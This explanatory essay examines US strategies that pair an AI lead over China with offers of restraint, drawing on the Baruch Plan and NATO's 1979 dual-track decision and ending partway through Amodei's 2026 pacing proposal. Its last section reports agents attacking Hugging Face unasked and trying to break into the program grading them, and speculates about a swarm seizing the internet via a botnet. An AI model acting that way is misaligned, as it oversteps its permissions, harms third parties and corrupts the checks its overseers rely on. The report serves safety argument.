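# Strategies that pair an AI lead over China with standing offers of restraint

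## Why pair a lead with an offer of restraint

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and American strategists treat the gap between them as a matter of national security. They usually measure a lead by how many months one country's best systems are ahead of the other's. Some of these strategists also fear the technology itself, since developers in a hurry may neglect safety, and would prefer that both countries go more slowly. A government with a hedged strategy tries to address both concerns by continuing to build its lead while holding open an offer of restraint that its rival can accept. Restraint here means choosing not to develop, deploy or use AI as fast or as aggressively as one could.

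Washington's main tool for keeping the lead is the export control, a legal limit on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models to a foreign country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after the release of ChatGPT, American policy settled on slowing China by using chips as a chokepoint. By then, three beliefs had become popular in policy circles: artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. AGI here means AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable people. For anyone who holds all three beliefs, a few months could decide who gains that dominance, so offering to slow down looks like conceding the race.

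### The argument for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an influential case for staying ahead. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy, and thought that by improving propaganda and surveillance it would, if anything, help autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they could set the terms on which it enters the world.

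Amodei's best guess at a method was an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment. The resulting advantage, which might be temporary, would give the coalition military superiority (the stick). The coalition would also offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to every country that supported its aims, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s had offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the position they held when the Soviet Union fell.

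This plan offers China a share of the proceeds, but only after China concedes the contest. It does not commit the coalition to slow down, so it makes no offer of mutual limits to a Chinese government that might want them. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Amodei remained doubtful about slowing down in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argued that if companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise without some means of enforcement. Later in 2026 he published a plan for slowing down within a lead.

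The idea of using a lead to make time for caution is older than that plan. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, spending the time on making its systems safe, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that this would go so smoothly. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not attack while the United States pulled away, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate Beijing into accepting its preferred regime or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. He also took it for granted that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, whereas the current Trump administration, in their view, has pursued dominance and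 shown little concern for whether the most advanced systems would do what their makers intend. That last doubt applies to any hedged strategy, because a lead gives a government time to be cautious but does not ensure that it will use the time that way.

### Two errors about Chinese intentions

Even if Washington wants both safety and an advantage, it has to guess how Beijing would respond to restraint, and it can guess wrong in either direction. If it mistakenly trusts China to return restraint rather than exploit it, the United States slows down while China does not, and loses its lead along with whatever bargaining power the lead carried. Amodei guards against this error in his early essays.

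Mistaken suspicion is the reverse error of treating a rival that would return restraint as one that would exploit it. In this case, the United States races against a country that would have been willing to slow down, which gives that country a reason to race. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that the United States would end up better placed than China, and that it would end up better off than if it had never raced. An arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even when one gains power over the other.

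Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of such a race. The United States might lose it. Uncertainty about who was ahead could start a war, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious flashpoint. Developers under pressure might also build systems that nobody can control. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

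Which error is more likely depends on what China is doing, and the evidence is thin. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest an attempt to get there first. This is reasonable evidence against an open national sprint, but much weaker evidence against a hidden one, since a government racing in secret would try to look as if it were not. They also warn that China may yet feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is already under way.

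A government that wants to avoid both errors needs to show that its restraint is real without making itself an easy victim. Reassurance means trying to convince a rival that it will not be attacked or exploited if it holds back. Announcements that one favours safety do little, because a state that planned to exploit its rival would say the same thing. A costly signal is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to make. For example, delaying a large training run for three months, in a way the rival can observe, gives up part of the lead, which a government set on dominance would hesitate to do.

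Strategists have put reassurance and the lead together in three forms:

- **Restraint on condition.** The leading country keeps going but states in advance that it will slow down, or accept limits, if its rival does so too. It gives up nothing until the rival answers, which protects it against mistaken trust. For the same reason the promise carries little weight as a signal.
- **Step-by-step reciprocity.** One side takes a small step of restraint and goes further only if the other side matches it. An exploiter can gain one step at most before the offer closes. The opening step has a real cost, and it tells the rival more than a promise would.
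- **Verification talks beside controls.** The leader keeps its export controls in place while the two governments work out how each could check that the other was keeping an agreement. This costs the least and commits neither side to slow down, though without some means of checking, neither of the other forms can go very far.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden from 2021 to 2025, is a prominent American advocate of the talks. In his Project Syndicate column on AI talks with China, which the Indian newspaper *Patrika* printed in Hindi, he recalls working in office to keep the United States ahead in AI, and argues that the two countries should talk precisely because they are competing so sharply. He concedes that AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons were, because inspectors could count warheads, while algorithms are hard to count and their full capabilities are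 hard to judge. In an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* with Sullivan as guest, the Biden administration's approach in its later years is summarised as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why a hedge can be attractive to a government that does not know which China it faces. The scores below rate how well each policy would serve the United States, from 0 to 10. They are illustrative and not estimated from data.

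| American policy | China would reciprocate | China would exploit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Unconditional restraint | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Hedge | 7 | 4 | 2 |

If China would reciprocate restraint, unconditional restraint does best because both countries slow down at once. The hedge reaches much the same result later, with some suspicion left over from the controls, while racing forfeits the chance of a mutual slowdown. If China would exploit restraint, racing does best. The hedge is slightly slower because it keeps its offer open, and unconditional restraint gives China the lead. The comparison depends only on the differences between strategies within each column, so it doesn't matter whether racing does better against one type of China than the other.

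Regret is the difference between the score a policy earns and the best score available in the same column. Racing against a reciprocating China earns 3 where 9 was possible, a regret of 6. Unconditional restraint against an exploiting China has a regret of 5. The hedge has a regret of 2 in one case and 1 in the other. On these numbers, a government that had no idea of the odds and mainly wanted to avoid a disastrous misjudgement would choose the hedge, because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

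If the government can put a probability on China's type, it can compare expected scores instead. Let *p* be the chance that China would reciprocate. Then:

- racing scores 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*
- unconditional restraint scores 9*p*
- the hedge scores 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*

The hedge has a higher expected score than racing when *p* is above 0.2, and a higher one than unconditional restraint when *p* is below about 0.67, so it is the best of the three between those values. At even odds it earns 5.5, against 4.5 for unconditional restraint and 4 for racing. Much of the hedge's appeal is that this range is wide. An official who thinks China will probably cheat and a colleague who thinks it will probably cooperate could both support the same policy.

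The calculation so far assumes that a China willing to reciprocate believes the American offer, but it may not. When a government tightens export controls while proposing mutual limits, its rival may disbelieve the offer, the threat or both. If China was willing to slow down but took the offer for a trick, it would race, and the United States would also have spent time and effort on a failed offer. Suppose this outcome scores 2.5, slightly worse than racing from the start.

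Let *q* be the probability that a reciprocating China believes the offer. The hedge then scores 7*q* + 2.5(1 − *q*), or 2.5 + 4.5*q*, against a reciprocating China and still scores 4 against an exploiting one. If the two types are equally likely, the hedge's expected score is 3.25 + 2.25*q*. That beats racing, which scores 4, only if *q* exceeds 1/3. It beats unconditional restraint, which scores 4.5, only if *q* exceeds 5/9, so a reciprocating China has to be somewhat more likely than not to believe the offer for the hedge to beat both.

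The case for hedging therefore depends on China believing the offer, and it weakens quickly as belief falls. When *q* is below about 0.38, no value of *p* makes the hedge the best of the three strategies. When *q* is zero, the hedge does worse than racing against either type of China. Its advantage in regret shrinks too. At *q* = 1/3, its average regret against a reciprocating China reaches 5, as large as the worst regret of unconditional restraint. How readily one side believes a stronger side's promises is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in experiments.

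The two probabilities may also move together, which the arithmetic leaves out. Measures that protect the lead, such as tighter controls, can make the offer harder to believe and can persuade a wavering Beijing that it should race, lowering both *q* and *p*. Generous opening steps may raise both, but they lead to a lower score if China turns out to be an exploiter.

### Planning for several futures

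Washington is uncertain about more than China's intentions. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that confident AI policies usually rest on hidden assumptions, which they organise around three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long period? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier or concentrating on putting existing technology to use? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

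Sullivan and Feldman advise picking the most likely world as a base case, testing each policy against it, and hedging against the worlds in which the United States would be most exposed. Policymakers would ask which policies work across several worlds, which ones Washington can reverse if the forecast changes, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along each of the three axes and revise the odds. This hedging is broader than a standing offer to China, since it treats an agreement on mutual restraint as one plausible move among many. In the most dangerous world, where superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile because of distrust, the difficulty of checking compliance and the reward for breaking it.

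In this framework, the scores in a table like the one above would also change from world to world. If superintelligence is possible and copying is easy, a secret sprint gives a shorter advantage and both countries have more to fear from terrorists and rogue states, which Sullivan and Feldman think could make a deal more viable. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States would have room to slow down unilaterally. If progress levels off, loss of control becomes a smaller concern and the contest is largely over whose systems other countries adopt, so an offer to slow frontier development would achieve much less.

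The ease of copying also matters because a lead that vanishes quickly leaves little time for caution. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to trade lasting safety for a passing advantage. His figures describe a gap in test scores, which does not translate directly into months of lead, and they predate the systems of 2026. Still, if leads fade at anything like that rate, racing is less useful than its advocates suppose, and so is the hedge, which relies on having a lead to hold in reserve.

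A more basic objection is that a hedge may be too weak whether China is determined to race or willing to reciprocate. Against a determined rival near superintelligence, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them and consider a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A government that holds some of this back to keep its offer believable might lose as a result. If China would have reciprocated, the remaining controls could be enough to spoil the offer. If these weaknesses lower the hedge's scores in the worked example (with the offer fully believed) from 7 and 4 to 5 and 2, its expected score becomes 2 + 3*p*, and either racing or unconditional restraint does better at every value of *p*. Yet the hedge's largest regret, now 4, is still the smallest of the three. A government that chose by regret alone would therefore adopt the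 hedge, even though no estimate of Chinese intentions could justify it by expected score.

Whether a hedge is that weak depends on its design, and Sullivan and Feldman's question about which policies Washington can reverse is a useful test. A government can release withheld chips later, but it cannot easily recover chips it has sold. A developer can resume a paused training run, though it loses the weeks spent paused. A hedge built from reversible steps keeps most of its value even if China exploits it, provided that Washington notices while its lead is still longer than the delay.

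## Two precedents: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and NATO's missile decision of 1979

The United States tried this combination twice during the Cold War, building nuclear weapons while offering the Soviet Union limits on them. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting the whole technology under an international authority. The talks failed, and both countries built large arsenals. In 1979 the United States and its NATO allies announced that they would station new missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations removed the need for them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing all their missiles of that kind. NATO's offer was better designed than the one of 1946, but the Soviet Union also had a different leader by 1987, so it is hard to tell how much the design contributed to the treaty.

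### The American offer of 1946

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, wanted an international agreement on atomic weapons because they expected the American lead to be short. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in September 1944 they argued the lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could give security against the bigger bombs to come. Their thinking shaped a March 1946 report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who chaired a public power agency. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, as his negotiator. Baruch revised the report's plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

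Under the Baruch Plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) explains why this would make cheating easier to spot. Anyone other than the Authority seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was really peaceful.

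The United States would give up its own bombs at the end of a sequence:

1. Countries would agree on a treaty and a charter for the Authority. Until they ratified the treaty, Washington would disclose only what other negotiators needed to understand its proposal.
2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, bring them under its control and take over dangerous plants in successive stages.
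3. Once the system was working effectively, with punishments for violators, bomb-making would stop and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs.

In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) traces this order to American fears about the transition. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith that other countries would take while America still had its bombs. Lilienthal's consultants wrote the section on stages reluctantly, because they thought building distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics.

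The planners also worried about what strategists now call a breakout, a secret advance by one party while an agreement is in force. The consultants estimated that a country which seized the Authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other states would have that year, the response window, to act before the breakout became decisive. Baruch gave a similar figure in his speech and warned that secret preparation could shorten it. He thought warning alone was not enough, so he added swift punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. Giving up the veto also reversed Washington's position, since it had wanted one in the UN Charter so that nobody could order American forces into action without its consent.

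The United States never set a date for giving up its own bombs. Acheson's covering letter left open how long the country would keep making them, and Baruch's delegation said only that the charter should fix the time. When Soviet delegates pressed the point, they were told that disarmament would come once working safeguards gave everyone security. The Commission, most of whose members sided with the United States, would decide when each stage was complete. Moscow would therefore have had to accept inspectors early in return for American disarmament at an unspecified later date.

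### Bikini and the Soviet reply

The US Navy, meanwhile, was preparing to explode two atomic bombs, one above and one beneath a fleet of target ships, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), Truman postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, because the original date clashed with the UN discussions. The Navy mainly wanted to learn how warships would fare in an atomic war, but some advisers also saw a diplomatic use for the tests. Conant argued that the Russians were more likely to agree to effective control if the United States kept its strength and went on producing bombs.

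The American government invited observers from every country on the Commission to watch the tests. One of the two Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, told an American scientist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets". Strategists call pairing pressure with offers in this way "mixed signals". Wu thinks that the tests, together with the vagueness about stages, may have cast doubt on American pledges. But the tests can't explain the initial Soviet response, because Moscow gave it before either bomb went off, though it knew the tests were coming.

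Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, delivered that answer on 19 June. His proposal reversed the American sequence, which required the Soviet Union to take the first risk. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would set up a system of control afterwards, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with bombs to destroy, would therefore have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

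Soviet policy did shift a little that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Wu reports that Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but offered almost nothing on hidden ones. A draft directive of November 1948, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, still made a ban on the weapons the condition for anything else.

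On 31 December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, four years after the first American test. American estimates of how long this would take had ranged from five to 25 years, and Wu suggests that such optimism encouraged officials to think they could insist on their own terms.

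### Could any American offer have succeeded?

Much of the evidence from the Soviet side suggests that Stalin would have refused any offer. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay in October 1946 that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

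But Gromyko added that Stalin knew well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This fits a second reading, that Moscow refused partly because it did not believe the offer. Washington did little to make the offer more believable. The Department of Energy's historians find that American officials considered no concessions on the overall scheme, and Wu finds that they paid little attention to what Moscow might accept. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War until September 1945, had wanted to bring the Soviets into atomic development as soon as possible after the war, before suspicion hardened, but Washington agreed its approach with Britain and Canada first. Lieberman, a historian whom Wu cites, speculates that Moscow might have accepted foreign inspectors in return for recognition of a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. Wu calls this a hypothesis that nobody could then prove or disprove.

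Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. In their account, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of 1946.

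Stalin would probably have refused a better offer too, but nobody made him one. Washington could learn little about his intentions from his refusal of the actual plan, because a Soviet government determined to have its own bomb would have rejected it, and so would a frightened one that doubted the Americans would ever disarm. The plan guarded against mistaken trust because the United States kept its bombs throughout, but an offer that both kinds of rival would reject cannot correct mistaken suspicion.

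### NATO's two tracks

By the 1970s the superpowers were roughly equal in intercontinental weapons, and the argument turned to the nuclear balance in Europe. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory but not the mainland United States. West European governments feared that an American president might not risk American cities to answer a threat aimed only at Europe. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a London speech in October 1977 that Soviet-American limits on intercontinental weapons would leave an imbalance in Europe.

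On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. They planned to deploy 572 American missiles with one warhead each, starting in late 1983. West Germany would receive 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, and 464 slower cruise missiles would go to West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. During the four years before deployment, the United States would negotiate with Moscow, and NATO would review its needs in light of the results. The ministers also promised a modest step that did not depend on a Soviet reply, the withdrawal of 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe.

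Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO dropped the plan, but it gave up that condition in the summer of 1980. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1981, shortly after President Reagan proposed the zero option, under which NATO would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Many observers thought he had chosen terms that Moscow was bound to refuse, since he was asking it to scrap hundreds of working missiles in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. Soviet negotiators also wanted to count British and French nuclear forces, which Washington would not accept.

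In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went beyond their instructions. On a walk in the woods of the Jura mountains near Geneva, they sketched a compromise in which each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads, for a total of 225, and each American launcher would carry four single-warhead cruise missiles, for a total of 300. NATO would give up the Pershing II, which worried Moscow most because it could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Officials in Washington objected to giving up a fast missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Moscow also rejected the package. Soviet leaders still had reason to hope that protest in Western Europe would stop the deployment without any concession from them.

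That hope ended on 22 November 1983, when the West German parliament voted to go ahead with the missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day. Moscow then announced that it would station more missiles of its own in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so carrying out the threat led at first to a further build-up.

The walkout came at the end of a frightening autumn. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher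 alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the exercise. In a 1990 report that stayed secret until 2015, a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

### The treaty of 1987

In January 1985 the two governments agreed to resume negotiations, and talks opened in March, the week Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to an agreement on missiles in Europe, but Gorbachev tied it to limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987. By the summer he had accepted the removal of these missiles from Asia as well as Europe, and he no longer insisted on compensation for British and French forces.

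The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists at the start, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the sites had closed. For 13 years they could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each country kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The United States had earlier sought a right to inspect suspected sites almost anywhere. It narrowed its demands in 1987 when the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree,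 partly because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

### Pressure or Gorbachev?

Supporters of the dual-track decision argue that deployment gave Moscow a reason to trade. Until deployment began in 1983, Moscow could hope that NATO's plan would collapse and that it could keep its SS-20s. Afterwards it could get rid of the Pershing IIs only by making concessions. The Soviet government agreed to resume negotiations two months before Gorbachev took office, so his arrival cannot explain that step. The treaty followed the zero option closely and went beyond it by banning shorter-range missiles. In his memoirs, Gorbachev compared the Pershing IIs to a pistol held to his country's head.

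The timing is a problem for this account, however. The zero option had been available for more than three years before Gorbachev took power, and his three predecessors did not accept it. The pressure peaked in late 1983, when it led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. Soviet alarm about Reagan's missile-defence programme may explain their return in January 1985 just as well as the Pershings do.

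Gorbachev also made concessions where NATO had no new missiles to trade. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 although the United States kept testing, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops. He wanted to reduce the military burden on a weak economy, and he had come to think that the SS-20s had made his country less safe. He might therefore have withdrawn many of the missiles even if NATO had deployed none of its own.

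Gorbachev's change of policy therefore better explains why Moscow accepted a deal when it did. The missiles and the standing offer do more to explain its terms, since without them he would have had less reason to accept a complete and verified ban. This is a weaker claim than saying that pressure plus an open offer produced the treaty. NATO kept a specific proposal available until a Soviet leader wanted it, and by then it had missiles of its own to give up.

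The wait strained the alliance. Around 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981 and around half a million in The Hague two years later, while women set up a peace camp outside the British base at Greenham Common. Schmidt's own party turned against the missiles after he lost office. The Dutch government put off its decision until 1985, and its share of the missiles never arrived. These divisions also weakened the alliance's bargaining position, because they gave Moscow a reason to wait.

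The higher risk of those years is harder to attribute to one policy. Reagan's wider military build-up and the Soviet leadership's own fears contributed to the war scare, which might have happened without the missiles. But the Pershing II's short flight time left Soviet officers less time to recognise a false alarm. If one of the errors of 1983 had led to war, nobody would now cite the dual-track decision as a success, and a fair assessment of the decision should include that danger even though war was avoided.

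### How the two cases compare

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Dual-track decision, 1979–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | American monopoly, which lasted four years | Rough equality overall, with the Soviets ahead in medium-range missiles |
| Order of concessions | International control first, American disarmament last | Both sides destroyed missiles during the same three years |
| Means of checking | International ownership of dangerous plants, never put into practice | Lists of missiles, inspections on site and permanent teams at two plants |
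| Change of leadership | Stalin in power throughout | Four Soviet leaders, with a new policy under the last |

A larger American lead did not make the offer of restraint more acceptable to the Soviet Union. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, he would have stopped his own programme while the United States still had bombs and the experience of making them. Wu observes that Soviet governments were almost always unwilling to negotiate from military inferiority. The INF Treaty, by contrast, left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons and neither behind the other. This is a problem for a hedged strategy, because the further ahead the United States is when it proposes limits, the more its proposal may look to China like an attempt to make the gap permanent.

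The order of concessions can make up for some of this. The stronger side can share the risk by acting at the same time as its rival, as in 1987, or go first, as President Kennedy did when he suspended atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. Baruch's plan did neither. An American proposal that China open its data centres now in return for an American slowdown at an unspecified later date would repeat Baruch's sequence.

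Both verification schemes treated possession itself as a violation. The Baruch Plan would have applied this to any dangerous nuclear plant in national hands, and the INF Treaty applied it to even a single banned missile once the period for destruction had ended. The treaty was much less demanding, because missiles and their factories are few and easy to recognise, whereas the Baruch Plan would have had an international body run part of every country's industry. Even so, the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, while the ban lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden cruise missile.

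Neither Baruch nor NATO could choose who led the Soviet Union. NATO's offer stayed open through the deaths of three Soviet leaders, but keeping an offer open that long helps only if the side making it can tolerate the delay and the weapon at issue changes little in the meantime.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty, and the missiles the two sides gave up in 1987 were essentially those they had argued about in 1979. AI systems and the leads that strategists want to bargain with change within months, so a government that had to wait for a Chinese leader like Gorbachev would probably lose its lead first.

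*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds broad agreement on the main differences between the two technologies. AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies develop most of it, whereas nuclear weapons are military devices and states controlled the early technology. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium or missiles, so many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips. Finally, governments after 1945 had seen the destruction of Hiroshima, while today's governments share no comparable view of the dangers of AI.

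Some of these differences make a hedge harder to carry out. If private companies own the leading systems, Washington cannot offer to pause them without first persuading or compelling the owners, and Beijing may doubt that Washington can do so. Because AI is generally useful, a country that restrained it would also give up benefits in fields such as medicine and manufacturing, which was not true of medium-range missiles. General usefulness also makes a ban harder to define. According to Hatz, Hickey's work concludes from the INF Treaty that inspectors need a technical way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Inspectors could distinguish missiles by range, but a training run for a civilian model may look much like one for a military model.

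A deeper difference, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that further nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. The INF Treaty depended on the low value of extra nuclear weapons. Both sides could scrap a whole class of missile because submarines, bombers and intercontinental missiles could cover many of the same targets. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The INF Treaty is not such an example, because those other weapons were available, and a country that agreed to hold back its most advanced AI might have no equivalent substitute.

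Other differences make AI look more promising. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their relations are less zero-sum. They also say the risk of accidents is harder to manage with AI than with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that shared this worry would have a reason to slow down that Stalin lacked, since he feared American bombs far more than his own.

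Opinions differ on whether the great powers need a crisis before agreeing to restraint. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue that the United States and China should move quickly to détente, based on AI arms control. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, are less hopeful. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They consider a similar bargain over AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

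Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail if applied to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the 1940s attempt at control is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the result. They advise learning from how officials formed their beliefs and handled information rather than from the outcome. The same caution applies to the INF Treaty, since its success owed so much to Gorbachev coming to power in March 1985.

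## Slowing down within a lead: Amodei's 2026 plan and what it would cost

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the United States begin some of its restraint before China had agreed to anything. Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan had left American restraint until the end of a long series of steps. Under Amodei's plan, American AI companies would slow down, but never by more than their lead over China, while Washington worked to lengthen that lead. Earlier that year, Amodei had doubted that democracies could risk holding back at all.

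### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He worried that this process, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

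An incident at OpenAI also alarmed Amodei. A swarm of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not treat the incident as a single firm's failure, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

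Campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023, and Amodei thinks their early calls made little sense because developers could have done little with the time. He compares studying AI risks in the weaker models of that period to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend).

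Pacing in this sense has no fixed speed. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Companies may find this easier to accept than a halt, but it is harder for a rival government to recognise, because to Beijing a company that is pacing looks much like one whose progress has slowed for other reasons.

### The steps and the limit

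Amodei divides the work into three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking has a precedent in the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
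2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
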